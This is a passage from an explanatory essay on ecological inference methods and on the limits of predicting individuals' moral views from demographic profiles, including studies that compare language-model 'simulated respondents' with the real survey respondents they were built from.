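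King's method lets a researcher add characteristics of the areas, and here the estimates depended heavily on which one was added. With income, they were 51% and 54%, close to the true values. With age, which Cho considers an equally reasonable choice, they were 17% and 62%. In another dataset, on votes for a Chinese American candidate in San Francisco, the basic model's estimates were within three percentage points of the true values for both groups.

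Cho and Gaines, in *The Limits of Ecological Inference*, explain why the diagnostic plots mislead. Researchers look for a region where many areas' lines cross and take it as the centre of the distribution of true pairs. But many different sets of true pairs could lie on the same lines, so the lines can cross in one region even when the true pairs have no single centre. The model's standard errors are then small but wrong.

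### Adjusting for the character of an area

Cho's example with income suggests that the most promising remedy is to compare only areas that are otherwise alike. The same article illustrates this with an invented election in six precincts, where 62% of minority voters and 43% of majority voters overall support Bill Clinton. Goodman's regression estimates 90% and 20%, and King's model estimates 77% and 30%.

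In the three precincts that lean Democratic, 70% of minority voters and 60% of majority voters support Clinton. In the three that lean Republican, the figures are 50% and 30%. More minority voters live in the Democratic precincts, so a single line through all six attributes to race what partly belongs to place. Fitting one line to each set of three precincts recovers all four rates. There are 320 minority voters in the Democratic precincts and 230 in the Republican ones, and weighting their rates accordingly gives

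(320 · 70% + 230 · 50%) / 550 = 62%

which is the true figure.

A measured characteristic like partisan leaning is called a covariate. The adjustment works if, among areas with the same covariates, a group's views don't depend on how common the group is or on how many people live there. This assumption is known as coarsening at random. With z_g for the covariates of area g, it says that

E[C_g | z_g, x_g, s_g] = E[C_g | z_g]

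and the same for N_g. Goodman's requirement is the special case with no covariates. For views on assisted dying, it would mean that Catholics in towns with the same income, age profile and history are equally opposed on average, whether they make up 10% of the town or 90%.

Combining the assumption with the accounting identity gives

E[y_g | x_g, z_g] = x_g · C(z_g) + (1 − x_g) · N(z_g)

where C(z_g) and N(z_g) are the two groups' average rates in areas with those covariates. The formula is always a straight line in the group's share, but the line may differ for each kind of area. A researcher therefore has to let the covariates change the slope as well as the height of the line, by multiplying them with the group shares in the regression.

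McCartan and Kuriwaki's estimator follows this formula. It regresses the area averages on the group shares multiplied by the covariates, including nonlinear terms and combinations of the covariates, with a penalty that keeps the many coefficients small. It then predicts what each area's average would be if everyone there belonged to the group, with the covariates unchanged, and averages these predictions, weighting each area by its number of group members. Finally, it adds a correction computed from the regression's errors and separately estimated weights. The result is right on average if either the regression or the weights are right.

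All of this depends on coarsening at random, which area data can't confirm. Checking it directly would require seeing whether C_g changes with x_g among similar areas, but C_g is not observed. A partial check is possible because the assumption implies a straight-line relation between an area's overall rate and the group's share for each kind of area, so a clear curve is evidence against it. But if both groups' rates rise equally fast with the group's share, the relation stays straight and the check can't detect the bias. McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a test of this kind but warn that it has limited power.

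*Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) is more optimistic, arguing that regression can test for aggregation bias and for the neighbourhood model, provided the groups' rates behave as random coefficients. But the test then still depends on an assumption about the missing quantities.

Adjusting for covariates worked very well in one test on real data. McCartan and Kuriwaki estimated the share of registered Republicans in each racial group from 1,759 precincts around Miami, where Florida's voter records give the true shares. Goodman's regression produced estimates that were 9 points too high for both white and Hispanic voters, and negative for Black and Asian voters. After adjusting for covariates, the estimates were off by 2 points for white voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters.

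Miami was a favourable case because observers already knew the main confounder, meaning a characteristic related both to a group's share of an area and to its members' views. Cuban Americans are more Republican than other Hispanic voters, and census data show where they live. In tracts where most Hispanic voters were Cuban American, 40% of Hispanic registrants were Republicans, compared with 24% elsewhere.

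### North Carolina and split tickets

Kuriwaki and McCartan ran a harder test in North Carolina, whose voter file lists the race and party of about 5.1 million people in 2,465 precincts. They gave each method only the precinct totals. The covariates for their own estimator were education, age, income, population density and distance to a large city or university. The table gives the percentage of each group registered as Democrats.

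| | White | Black | White-Black gap | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter file (true values) | 19.5 | 73.8 | 54 | 33.2 |
| Goodman's regression | 17.5 | 84.8 | 67 | 8.1 |
| King's model | 13.8 | 85.8 | 72 | 85.9 |
| Covariate-adjusted estimator | 17.6 | 84.2 | 67 | 28.7 |

All three methods found that Black voters were much more Democratic than white voters, but overstated the gap. The covariate-adjusted estimate of the gap was about 5 points closer to the truth than the estimate from King's model, but barely closer than the one from Goodman's regression, which uses no covariates. The adjustment did improve the estimates for Hispanic voters a great deal.

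The exaggeration arises because Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more Democratic than Black voters in mixed ones. The estimate for Black voters is the regression line's value at a Black share of 100%, and the precincts nearest that end influence it most. In effect, the regression treats Black voters in those precincts as typical of Black voters everywhere, and white voters in the whitest precincts as typical of white voters everywhere.

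The same authors also tested estimates of ticket-splitting, or voting for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's candidate for Congress. The groups here are the supporters of each presidential candidate. Anonymous records of individual ballots from 2020 gave the true rates in 63 congressional districts. Among supporters of the two main presidential candidates, the overall rate was 5.2%.

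Every method tended to underestimate this. Regression without covariates was off by 3.4 points on average, a large error for a rate of about 5%, and adding covariates helped only modestly. An older method that transforms the percentages before fitting did best. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican incumbent for Congress, but the fitted line implied that 9% of them did, along with 102% of Donald Trump's voters.

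The cause is again a difference between concentrated and mixed areas. Both Biden's and Trump's voters were least likely to split their tickets in precincts where nearly everyone voted for their candidate. Covariates can't do much about this because the precincts differ in the group's share itself, and holding that share fixed would leave no variation to compare.

### Other ways the estimates fail

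Confounding is the main source of error in these tests, but estimates can fail even without it. Few areas consist entirely of one group, so the line usually has to extend beyond the data. In North Carolina, no precinct was more than 27% Hispanic. If chance tilts the line by 2 points over that range, the estimate at 100% moves by more than 7 points. This explains how two methods that share an assumption could produce estimates of 8% and 86% for Democratic registration among Hispanics. The 86% estimate came from King's model, with a standard error of about 1 point, but the true figure was 33%.

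A single unusual area can also distort a regression estimate. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which about 50% of a group said yes. The group made up a small share of most precincts, and regression recovered its true rate almost perfectly. They then added one precinct where the group made up 90% of residents and every member of the group there said yes. The true rate rose only to 53%, but the estimate was now more than 40 points off. Such a precinct has high leverage because the group's share of its residents is far from the shares in the other precincts. Adding a covariate that distinguished it from the rest brought the estimate back to 51%.

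If a group's share hardly varies between areas, the estimated slope is mostly noise. Estimates of how women and men vote are unstable because nearly every area is about half female. A regression on area data would be equally unreliable for gender differences in moral views. Adding covariates can make the problem worse if they account for what little variation there is. In the Wallace example, the share of a county's population enslaved in 1860 is a plausible confounder, but it predicts the Black share in 1968 so closely that little variation is left for estimating the slope.

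Methods for questions with several answers can also give inaccurate estimates when one answer is rare. In North Carolina, a widely used model of this type estimated Democratic registration among Black voters at 83% when the researchers merged the few Libertarians with the independents. When they treated Libertarians, 0.6% of voters, as a separate category, the estimate fell to 42%. The true value was 74%. This is probably because the model uses very few parameters to describe the variation in all answer shares, so fitting a share near zero distorts the larger ones. Moral questions often have rare answers too. In Jordan, for example, most people chose the same end of the euthanasia scale.

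### How large the bias could be

Since nobody can verify coarsening at random, McCartan and Kuriwaki ask how badly it would have to fail to change a conclusion. Suppose it holds once the researcher also takes account of some unmeasured characteristic U. The bias from leaving U out is then at most

|bias| ≤ ρ · S · C_γ · C_α

C_γ² is the share of the remaining variation in area averages that U would explain, after accounting for group shares and measured covariates. C_α² grows with the share of the remaining variation in group shares that U would explain. Neither C term has anything to do with the group's rate. Both have to be sizeable for U to distort the estimate, because a characteristic unrelated to people's answers, or to where the group lives, can't confound it. ρ is a correlation, and its maximum of 1 gives the worst case. S is a scale factor computed from the data, and it is larger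 when area averages are noisy or group shares vary little.

If S is 0.5 and both squared terms are 0.1, the largest possible bias is 0.5 · √0.1 · √0.1 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. To judge which values are plausible, researchers can treat each measured covariate as if it were the missing one. They can also report a robustness value, which is how large both squared terms for U would have to be to produce a bias of a given size.

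In North Carolina, omitting any one measured covariate would have added less than 10 points of bias. A confounder would have to be far stronger than any of these to erase the gap of more than 60 points between Black and white voters, so the finding that the two groups differ is secure. In the Wallace data, omitting state as a covariate could have produced a bias of nearly 100 points, a clear sign that the estimate of −10 points is unreliable.

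The analysis doesn't reveal the actual bias, though. Even after adjustment, the estimate of the North Carolina gap was off by more than 10 points, more than the benchmark for any single covariate would have suggested. A researcher without the voter file could have been confident that a large gap existed and still been wrong about its size.

### Too uniform and too far apart

Regression-based estimates in these tests mostly exaggerated the differences between groups. They made Black voters in North Carolina look more solidly Democratic than they were, and white voters less Democratic. In Los Angeles, the estimated gap between Hispanic and other voters was more than twice the real one, and estimates from the California survey showed a large educational gap where there was almost none. The estimates also overstated how loyal each presidential candidate's supporters were to their party.

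The mean of a yes/no item fixes its variance, so an estimate that pushes a group's average towards 0 or 100% also understates disagreement within the group. The true variance in Democratic registration among Black voters is 0.19, but King's estimate implies 0.12. The method understates the variation among Black voters by more than a third, while overstating their difference from white voters.

Ecological inference doesn't always produce this pattern. The neighbourhood model erred the other way in Los Angeles, and the Wallace data reversed the gap. Groups appear too uniform and too far apart when their members are most distinctive where they are most concentrated and the method gives those places the most weight. The first condition may well hold for moral views, if Catholics in strongly Catholic towns are more opposed to assisted dying than Catholics elsewhere. A language model trained on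 text about Catholics that came mainly from such communities would be skewed in a similar way. This is one possible reason why studies of simulated respondents report exaggerated group differences.

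## How much of people's moral disagreement demographics explain

Even a language model that avoided all of these errors and predicted the true average answer for every profile would be wrong about many individuals, because people with the same profile disagree. The accuracy it could reach depends on the explained share, which was only 1.4% for birthplace and literacy in Robinson's census data and is also small for most of the moral questions studied.

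### The limit on any prediction from a profile

As before, write a person's answer as the conditional mean for their profile plus a deviation:

Y = M + d

The deviations average to zero within every profile, so they are uncorrelated with the conditional mean M. The variance of the answers therefore splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(M) + Var(d)

Var(M) is the variation between profiles and Var(d) is the variation within them. The explained share is

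R² = Var(M) / Var(Y)

Suppose half of a population has a profile that averages 4 on the ten-point euthanasia item, the other half has a profile that averages 6, and the standard deviation within each half is 3. Each average is one point from the overall average of 5, so the variance between profiles is 1. The variance within them is 9, so the explained share is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If answers in each half are roughly bell-shaped and we pick one person at random from each, the person from the less accepting half will be the more accepting of the two about a third of the time, even though a two-point gap would look large in a bar chart.

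Now consider a predictor that always gives the true conditional mean. Its covariance with people's answers is Var(M), because M is unrelated to d. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

corr(M, Y) = Var(M) / (SD(M) · SD(Y)) = SD(M) / SD(Y) = √R²

No person or machine that receives only the profile can make guesses whose correlation with people's answers exceeds √R². Such guesses can relate to the answers only through M, so their correlation with the answers is √R² times their correlation with M, which can't exceed 1.

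Another predictor draws a random answer from the true distribution for the profile. Its answer is S = M + e, where e varies just as d does but has nothing to do with the particular person's d. The covariance with people's answers is still Var(M), but S varies as much as Y, so

corr(S, Y) = Var(M) / Var(Y) = R²

When demographics explain 10% of the variance in people's answers, the conditional mean has a correlation of 0.32 with those answers, and random draws have a correlation of 0.10. The conditional mean is the better guess about each person, but it is the same for everyone in a group, and its standard deviation across all groups is only 0.32 times that of the human answers. Random draws have the right spread, but their expected squared error is 1.8 times the variance of the human answers, compared with 0.9 for the conditional mean and 1.0 for giving everyone the overall average. Random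 draws do worse than the overall average whenever demographics explain less than half of the variance.

A simulation can also compromise by adding a smaller amount of noise to the conditional mean. Its correlation with individuals is then

corr(S, Y) = R² / spread ratio

where the spread ratio is the standard deviation of simulated answers divided by that of human answers. With a share of 0.10, a spread ratio of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.20. Stretching the group averages apart until the overall spread looks right doesn't help. The correlation stays at 0.32, but the differences between groups become about three times too large, and there is still no disagreement within them.

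### Differences between countries

Country seems to be the most informative of the attributes that usually appear in a persona. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) compared 86,272 people from 60 countries on 22 variables, including moral attitudes, values and trust. They grouped people by gender, age, education, income, country and religious denomination, and calculated how much the answers of each pair of groups overlapped. The average overlap was above 90%. It was smallest for countries, according to the researchers' summary in Science Trends.

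Overlap translates into an explained share. If two equally large groups differ by D within-group standard deviations, each average lies D/2 from the middle, and the share is

R² = D² / (D² + 4)

Psychologists conventionally call a difference between two group averages large when it reaches 0.8 standard deviations. Two bell-shaped distributions that far apart still overlap by 69%, and group membership explains 14% of the variation between individuals. When the overlap is 90%, membership explains less than 2%.

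Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, tested some psychologists' claim that culture determines people's values. They used three datasets that measured values differently: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. People nearly everywhere rated values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important. Only conformity values showed a pattern that would make them suitable for measuring culture as a system of shared meanings.

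How much variation culture must explain to count as a strong influence is partly a matter of judgement, so *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* compared values with personality, which few people think culture determines. Among 144,857 workers from 31 language groups, language group explained 7% to 17% of the variation in each value dimension and 3% to 12% for personality. The researchers didn't find this difference convincing. Even at 17%, a guess based on language group could correlate at most 0.41 with a worker's own values.

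Country explains more of the variation in answers to some moral questions than to others. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated the share of variation between countries for 243 World Values Survey variables. Their main analysis covered 87,882 people in 59 countries, and a larger dataset of 147,260 people in 88 countries included 139 of the variables. A panel of 20 judges sorted the questions by subject. The right-hand column below shows the square root of each subject's average share, so it is only approximate for any single question.

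| Subject | Variation between countries | Best correlation from country alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 0.56 |
| Religion | 26% | 0.51 |
| Migration | 17% | 0.41 |
| Corruption | 17% | 0.41 |
| Economy | 13% | 0.36 |
| Science and technology | 9% | 0.30 |

A person's country is thus fairly informative about their views on sexual morality, much more so than about their views on the economy. Saucier and colleagues (2014) found a similar ordering in a survey of about 8,000 people, mostly students, in 30 countries. Countries differed most on religion, family roles and ethnonationalism, and moderately on moral foundations. But even for sexuality, more than two thirds of the variation lies within countries, and differences between countries accounted for no more than half of the variation in any variable Palikot and colleagues studied.

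Demographics can explain a low share of the variation in a moral view even when people mostly agree about it. People in nearly all countries consider family important, so a persona that says so will usually be right whatever its nationality. People also tend to agree with others in their country about everyday conduct, such as how to behave in an office or a park. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, contrast such norms with contentious issues like abortion. They surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and found that societies differed in ways that matched their moral priorities. Country is a good predictor of an individual's view when people in a society agree with each other but not with outsiders.

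The explained share also depends on who is in the population. If a health assistant's users come from all over the world, knowing that one of them is Polish helps predict her views on sexual morality. This doesn't help if all the users are Polish, so predictions must then rely on the other attributes in her profile.

### Age, sex and other attributes within a country

Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, analysed answers to the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire from 1,659 people in the UK and about 830 in the US. Older people scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity in both countries and lower on equality. Women scored higher on care and equality, and men on proportionality, loyalty and authority.

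The study gives these effects in standard deviations. Squaring the age and sex effects and adding them gives roughly how much of the variation the two attributes explain together, assuming that they were unrelated to each other in the samples:

| Moral foundation | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 3% | 3% |
| Equality | 5% | 2% |
| Proportionality | 3% | 1% |
| Loyalty | 10% | 4% |
| Authority | 7% | 3% |
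| Purity | 4% | 1% |

The highest of the twelve figures, for loyalty in the US, is close to the 0.10 in the worked example. If a simulation gave each American the true average loyalty score for their age and sex, its scores would correlate with people's actual scores at about 0.3. For purity in the UK, the correlation would be below 0.1.

Zakharin and Bates emphasise that small yearly differences add up. They estimate that an 80-year-old scores 0.78 standard deviations higher than an 18-year-old on the "binding" foundations (loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality in their analysis), which they describe as a substantially different moral worldview. The gap is large, but the scores of 18-year-olds and 80-year-olds would still overlap by about 70%. Because most adults fall between these ages, the correlation with age across the whole sample is only about 0.18, so age explains 3% of the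 variation.

Other attributes explain little more. In *The Cultural Divide*, Desmet and Wacziarg (2018) grouped respondents to the US General Social Survey in 11 ways, including by gender, race, region, income, education and religion. For each grouping, they calculated the fraction of all differences in values that lay between groups. That fraction was extremely small, so most of the disagreement was within groups. The 76 questions they used covered religious belief, public policy, moral values and tolerance of other lifestyles, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

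In *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017) found that ethnic identity significantly predicts people's norms, values and attitudes across 76 countries, but that these vary more within ethnic groups than between them. In large samples, an attribute can easily be a statistically significant predictor even if it predicts any one person's views poorly.

Small differences between groups are of little use to a developer simulating one user, but they can matter for other purposes, such as studying conflict. In an article for ProMarket, Desmet and Wacziarg point out that cultural divides between ethnic groups are small almost everywhere, but that countries with larger divides have more civil conflict and provide fewer public goods.

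### Religiosity and politics

Some persona prompts include political orientation or religiosity, which predict certain moral views much better than age or sex. In one study in *The amoral atheist?*, religiosity explained 32% of the variation in how strongly people endorsed the binding foundations, after accounting for gender, age and education. Predictions based on religiosity could therefore correlate at up to 0.57 with individuals' scores on those foundations. But religiosity was unrelated to the "individualizing" foundations, which concern harm and fairness to individuals. Telling a model that a user is devout should therefore help it predict the user's views on chastity, but not how strongly the user objects to cruelty.

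Calling the effect of religiosity or conservatism demographic is misleading, because researchers measure both by asking people about their beliefs and attitudes, not by recording facts such as age or sex, as a census can. Questions about political orientation partly measure views on tradition and authority, which the Moral Foundations Questionnaire also measures. Including the answers in a profile amounts to giving the model part of the moral outlook it is supposed to infer.

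The denomination in a typical persona is somewhere in between. "Catholic" may describe someone who attends mass every day or someone who was baptised and never went back. In a mostly Catholic country, the label also separates few people from the majority, so it can't explain much of the moral disagreement there.

These attributes also overlap. *The amoral atheist?* reports that the variation explained by religiosity fell from 32% to 17% after controlling for political orientation, because religious people tend to be more conservative. Adding up the separate shares for country, religion, politics and age therefore usually overestimates how much the whole profile explains.

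The published version of *The Cultural Divide* (2021), which extends the data to 2018, reports that cultural divides in the US have grown between religious groups and between political orientations, while those between genders and between urban and rural areas have stayed flat or narrowed. A persona without religion or politics therefore leaves out two attributes that increasingly separate Americans' values.

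### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) asked people to decide specific cases, whereas the studies discussed so far asked about their values and attitudes. Its website presented dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the user chooses which of two groups the car will kill. The dilemmas varied the age, sex, fitness, status, number and species of the characters, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. People in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions.

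Users preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, so they chose the young about three times in four.

After a session of 13 dilemmas, users could fill in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views. The researchers had usable answers from 492,921 people and used all six characteristics to predict their decisions. Every effect was below 0.1. When they split users in two on each characteristic, such as into more and less educated, no group reversed any of the nine average preferences. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, although women did so more strongly.

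Moral Machine users disagreed with each other. About a quarter of their choices between young and old favoured the old, and the six characteristics barely predict who made those choices. Even political and religious views helped little, although religiosity strongly predicts the binding moral foundations. A persona that gives the majority answer to a Moral Machine dilemma will often match the person it represents, but it would match about as often with a different profile.

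Several features of the experiment may make demographics look less predictive than they are. Users chose to visit the website, and most were university-educated men in their twenties or thirties, so the sample had less demographic variety than the general population. The researchers also predicted single decisions, and many other details of the dilemma varied at the same time. Each session had only two dilemmas focused on age, for instance, which is too few to measure one person's preference well.

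Forcing people to choose between two groups is a more basic problem, because how much people appear to disagree, and about what, depends partly on the answers a study allows. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) also let people choose to treat the two groups equally, and most did so when the choice concerned gender, age or status. Support for this option also depended on its wording, falling by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions when the description was less flattering.

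Differences between countries were easier to see than differences between individuals. Awad and colleagues compared average preferences in 130 countries, which fell into three broad clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a mostly Latin American "Southern" cluster. Across 72 countries, a country's cultural distance from the US correlated at 0.49 with how much its users' answers to the dilemmas differed from those of US users.

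Such correlations easily lead to Robinson's error. Users in countries with individualistic cultures more strongly preferred saving the larger number of people, but it doesn't follow that an individualistic person prefers this more strongly than a less individualistic neighbour. Averaging over thousands of users also removes most individual variation, so a correlation that looks strong across countries may explain very little about one user.

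### How values go together

Simulating a whole moral outlook also requires knowing which views tend to occur in the same person, and country-level data can give the wrong answer. Suppose one person in a country scores 2 on loyalty and 4 on equality, and another scores 4 on loyalty and 2 on equality. In a second country, one person scores 4 on loyalty and 6 on equality, and another scores 6 on loyalty and 4 on equality. Within each country, the person who cares more about loyalty cares less about equality. But the first country averages 3 on both values and the second averages 5 on both, so the country with the higher loyalty score also has the higher equality score. Across all four people, the correlation is zero.

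Researchers have long suspected that this happens with real values. The psychologist Geert Hofstede identified four value dimensions by comparing countries but found no matching dimensions among individuals, and Schwartz developed separate sets of values for individuals and countries. In *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010) tested how much the two levels differ. Using data from Schwartz's value survey in 53 and 66 countries, they made one map of values for individuals and one for countries, placing values that go together close to each other. They then rotated and rescaled the maps to see how well they matched.

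The country-level and individual-level structures of values were substantially similar, though not identical. Some of the mismatch arose because 50 or 60 countries is a small sample and because a few items changed position between the maps. This is reassuring for anyone who learns about values from country comparisons, since most of the pattern carries over to individuals. But the pattern only describes which values go together, so a simulation could reproduce it and still give a particular person the wrong values.

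Country averages can also hide opposed groups, as the euthanasia item illustrated. In Schwartz's theory, people who value excitement and novelty tend to care less about tradition, so a country split between novelty-seekers and traditionalists may have middling averages for both values. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020) criticises the use of averages for this reason. It instead matches each respondent to one of ten typical rankings of values, leaving out people who fit none, and describes a country by how common each ranking is. A simulation using this approach would sample Polish personas from the rankings found in Poland instead of giving every persona the Polish average.

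### How much of the variation is measurement error

One objection to all of these figures is that they count noise as disagreement. People misread questions, hesitate between neighbouring answers and reply differently a week later. This noise increases the variation within groups but hardly affects the averages of large groups, so demographics appear to explain less of the disagreement than they do.

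Statisticians can correct for this if they know a measure's reliability, which is the fraction of the variance in answers that reflects stable differences between people. If the errors are random and unrelated to the profile,

true share = observed share / reliability

If demographic profiles explain 0.10 of the observed variation in people's moral views and the measure's reliability is 0.7, they explain 0.14 of the stable variation. This correction raises the highest possible correlation between predictions from profiles and people's stable views from 0.32 to 0.38. With a reliability of 0.5, the share is 0.20 and the correlation is 0.45. For profiles to explain half of the stable variation, the reliability would have to be 0.2, which would make the measure nearly useless.

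The correction therefore matters little for age and sex. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire averages six items for each foundation, which already cancels out some of the noise. If its loyalty scale had a reliability of 0.8, the highest share calculated above would rise from 10% to 12%. The correction matters more for single questions on which countries differ widely. If questions about sexuality had a reliability of 0.7, the share between countries would rise from 31% to 44%, and at 0.6 it would exceed 50%. Country may account for about half of people's stable views on some sexual and religious questions.

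Differences between samples seem to affect the correlation between age and the binding foundations at least as much as the choice of questionnaire does. Zakharin and Bates suggest that better measurement has strengthened this correlation, which averaged about 0.16 in their data, compared with roughly 0.06 in a meta-analysis of 492,298 people who took the older questionnaire. That would raise the share of variation explained by age from less than half a percent to between 2% and 3%. But a New Zealand study they cite found correlations of 0.26 to 0.29 for loyalty, authority and purity with the older questionnaire, and Atari and colleagues found 0.04 to 0.12 for the binding foundations with the new one.

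Part of the improvement may also come from measuring different moral concerns separately. The older questionnaire had a single fairness scale, whereas the new one distinguishes equality from proportionality. In the US sample, support for equality fell with age and support for proportionality rose, so a scale that combined them would have hidden both trends. Dividing by the reliability wouldn't correct this, because it adjusts only for random noise.

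Other errors affect whole groups and can bias the share in either direction. If people in one country tend to choose the ends of a scale, their country may look more different from others than it is. If people judge how traditional they are against their compatriots, real differences between countries may disappear. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out both explanations for their results, so the broad agreement they found across countries is unlikely to result from how people use the scales.

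Whether to make the correction depends on what the simulation is for. A developer who wants to know a user's settled view of assisted dying can reasonably use the corrected share. But if the developer scores the simulation against the answers people gave, the limit is the square root of the uncorrected share, because a profile can predict neither a respondent's response errors nor their real disagreement with similar people.

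## Simulated respondents compared with the people they were built from

The explained share limits how well anyone can predict a person's answers from a profile, but a language model may fall well short of that limit. To measure the gap, researchers need to compare the model's answers with those of the real person behind each profile. Four studies from 2026 do this for attitudes and economic preferences, and in all four the simulated answers match individuals poorly.

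### The matched design

In a matched design, researchers write a persona from a real survey respondent's recorded attributes. The model then answers other questions from the same survey as that persona, and the researchers compare its answers with the respondent's. They repeat this for thousands of people and calculate how closely the simulated and real answers agree on each question.

Researchers can tell whether a simulation recovers individuals' views only by comparing each simulated respondent with the person it was built from, because shuffling the answers among the simulated respondents would leave the average and spread unchanged. If 60% of both the real and the simulated respondents oppose assisted dying, the simulation could be right about everyone or about as few as one person in five.

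A matched test can still overstate the model's accuracy if the persona contains the answer. Chuyao Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, describes an early trial in which the personas stated how many people the respondent could discuss intimate matters with, and the model was asked that same question. Simulated answers to it correlated at 0.85 with real ones, but the correlation fell to 0.04 when Wang removed that detail from the personas.

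Pooling people from different countries can also inflate the result. A model that reflects only the average difference in trust between countries will seem to predict individuals in a mixed sample, even if it can't distinguish between people from the same country. Calculating correlations separately within each country is a stricter test.

### What a country's name adds

Wang took 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey and described each person in a paragraph covering 20 variables, including gender, age, education, income, region and political orientation. Two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, then answered 42 questions on topics such as trust, immigration, religion and gay rights. Qwen did better, so the figures below are for Qwen unless stated otherwise.

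For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated country averages with the 30 real ones to test how well the simulation ranked countries. Wang also varied what the persona contained, and made two sets of predictions from survey and economic data without a language model.

| Basis for the prediction | Median correlation with real country averages |
|---|---|
| Persona with gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
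| Persona with country name only | 0.52 |
| Persona with gender, age, birth year and country name | 0.52 |
| Persona with all 20 variables | 0.44 |
| Average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 |
| Region and GDP per person | 0.62 |

Almost all of the model's success came from the country's name. Gender and age added nothing, and political and socioeconomic details slightly lowered the correlation. Including income made the rankings worse even on questions about income. Two identical runs typically differed by 0.06 on a question, so smaller differences in the table mean little.

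Wang then gave each persona the name of a wrong country and changed nothing else in the profile. On questions whose answer scales ran in the usual direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The name therefore affected the model's answers, but they weren't clearly closer to the averages of the named country than to those of the real one. Other details, such as types of schooling, may have pulled the answers toward the real country, because a simple classifier could identify it from profiles with no country name 29% of the time, compared with 3% by chance.

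Wang concludes that the name works as a "country-level assumption", which details about a respondent don't change. That assumption could come from surveys in the training text or from national stereotypes, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

Within countries, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to the real ones. The median correlation was at most 0.028 for either model, whether the prompt asked the model to answer as the person or to predict what the person would say. When Wang ran the same profiles twice, 95% of the within-country variation in Qwen's answers was random variation between runs.

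The profiles contained useful information. A simple regression on age, gender, years of education, household income and left-right self-placement predicted people's answers within countries with a median correlation of 0.210. Wang calls these five variables demographic, although left-right self-placement is an attitude. The regression had an advantage over the models because Wang fitted it to the survey answers, which the models never received. Even so, it accounted for only about 4% of the variation within countries (0.210²), and the models accounted for far less.

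The model could match a country's average answers closely without predicting individuals' answers. Across the 42 questions, Switzerland's simulated averages correlated at 0.91 with the real ones, but the mean correlation with Swiss individuals was 0.014. Israel had the highest mean correlation with individuals, at 0.077, and its averages correlated at 0.75.

### Rankings that came out backwards

On 11 of the 42 questions, the simulated country averages were negatively correlated with the real ones. The two strongest negative correlations were on questions about gay rights, at −0.82 for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish and −0.73 for whether same-sex couples should have the right to adopt. On both questions, less accepting countries tended to appear more accepting in the simulation.

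The reversals came mostly from the answer scale. On these questions, 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement, but Wang's prompts gave only the range of numbers, and the model apparently took higher numbers to mean more agreement. Ten of the 11 reversed rankings involved questions where a higher number means less of what the question asks about. In the early trial, some personas even stated how often the person attended religious services, yet the model's answers to that same question still had a correlation of −0.37 with people's real answers.

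Wang tested this explanation on 22 questions by labelling the ends of the scale in words. When the scale had only numbers, adding the country's name improved the rankings on ordinary questions and worsened them on reverse-coded ones. When the ends were labelled, adding the name improved the rankings on every ordinary question and on 8 of 10 reverse-coded questions, including the two above. Llama showed the same pattern. A third question about gay people, which asked whether respondents would be ashamed of a gay relative, was unusable because the model gave nearly the same answer for everyone.

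If the reversal is only a misread scale, the model's associations rank countries on acceptance of gay people about as well as on trust in the police, where the correlation was 0.82. This is plausible, since attitudes to sexuality vary more between countries than most attitudes do. But within countries, the correlation with individuals was −0.085 on the question about living freely. Even with the sign flipped, it would explain less than 1% of the variation, so a model can rank countries by acceptance while predicting almost nothing about which of their citizens are more accepting.

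Labelling the scale also improved the simulation of individuals, raising the median correlation within countries on the 22 questions from 0.010 to 0.079. An unclear prompt therefore caused some of the failure in Wang's main experiment, although 0.079 is still well below the regression's 0.210.

The comparison with neighbouring countries is stronger evidence against using models to estimate averages. Wang predicted each country's average on a question by averaging the other countries in its region. This ranked countries about as well as the best persona did, and its predictions were much closer to the actual values, with a typical error of 5.6% of the scale's length, compared with 18% for the model with full profiles. The neighbours' average was closer on 41 of the 42 questions, so the misread scales can't fully explain the model's larger errors. This method requires survey data from nearby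 countries on the same question, and a model may still be useful for rough rankings where no such data exist.

### Personas that include people's values

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used the same survey with newer commercial models and much more informative personas. They built 14,000 personas, 500 from each of 28 countries, and gave each one to both Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The models answered 15 questions about trust, politics, immigration, redistribution, obedience, loyalty to leaders, climate change, religion and life satisfaction. The prompts listed the possible answers, written in words for most questions.

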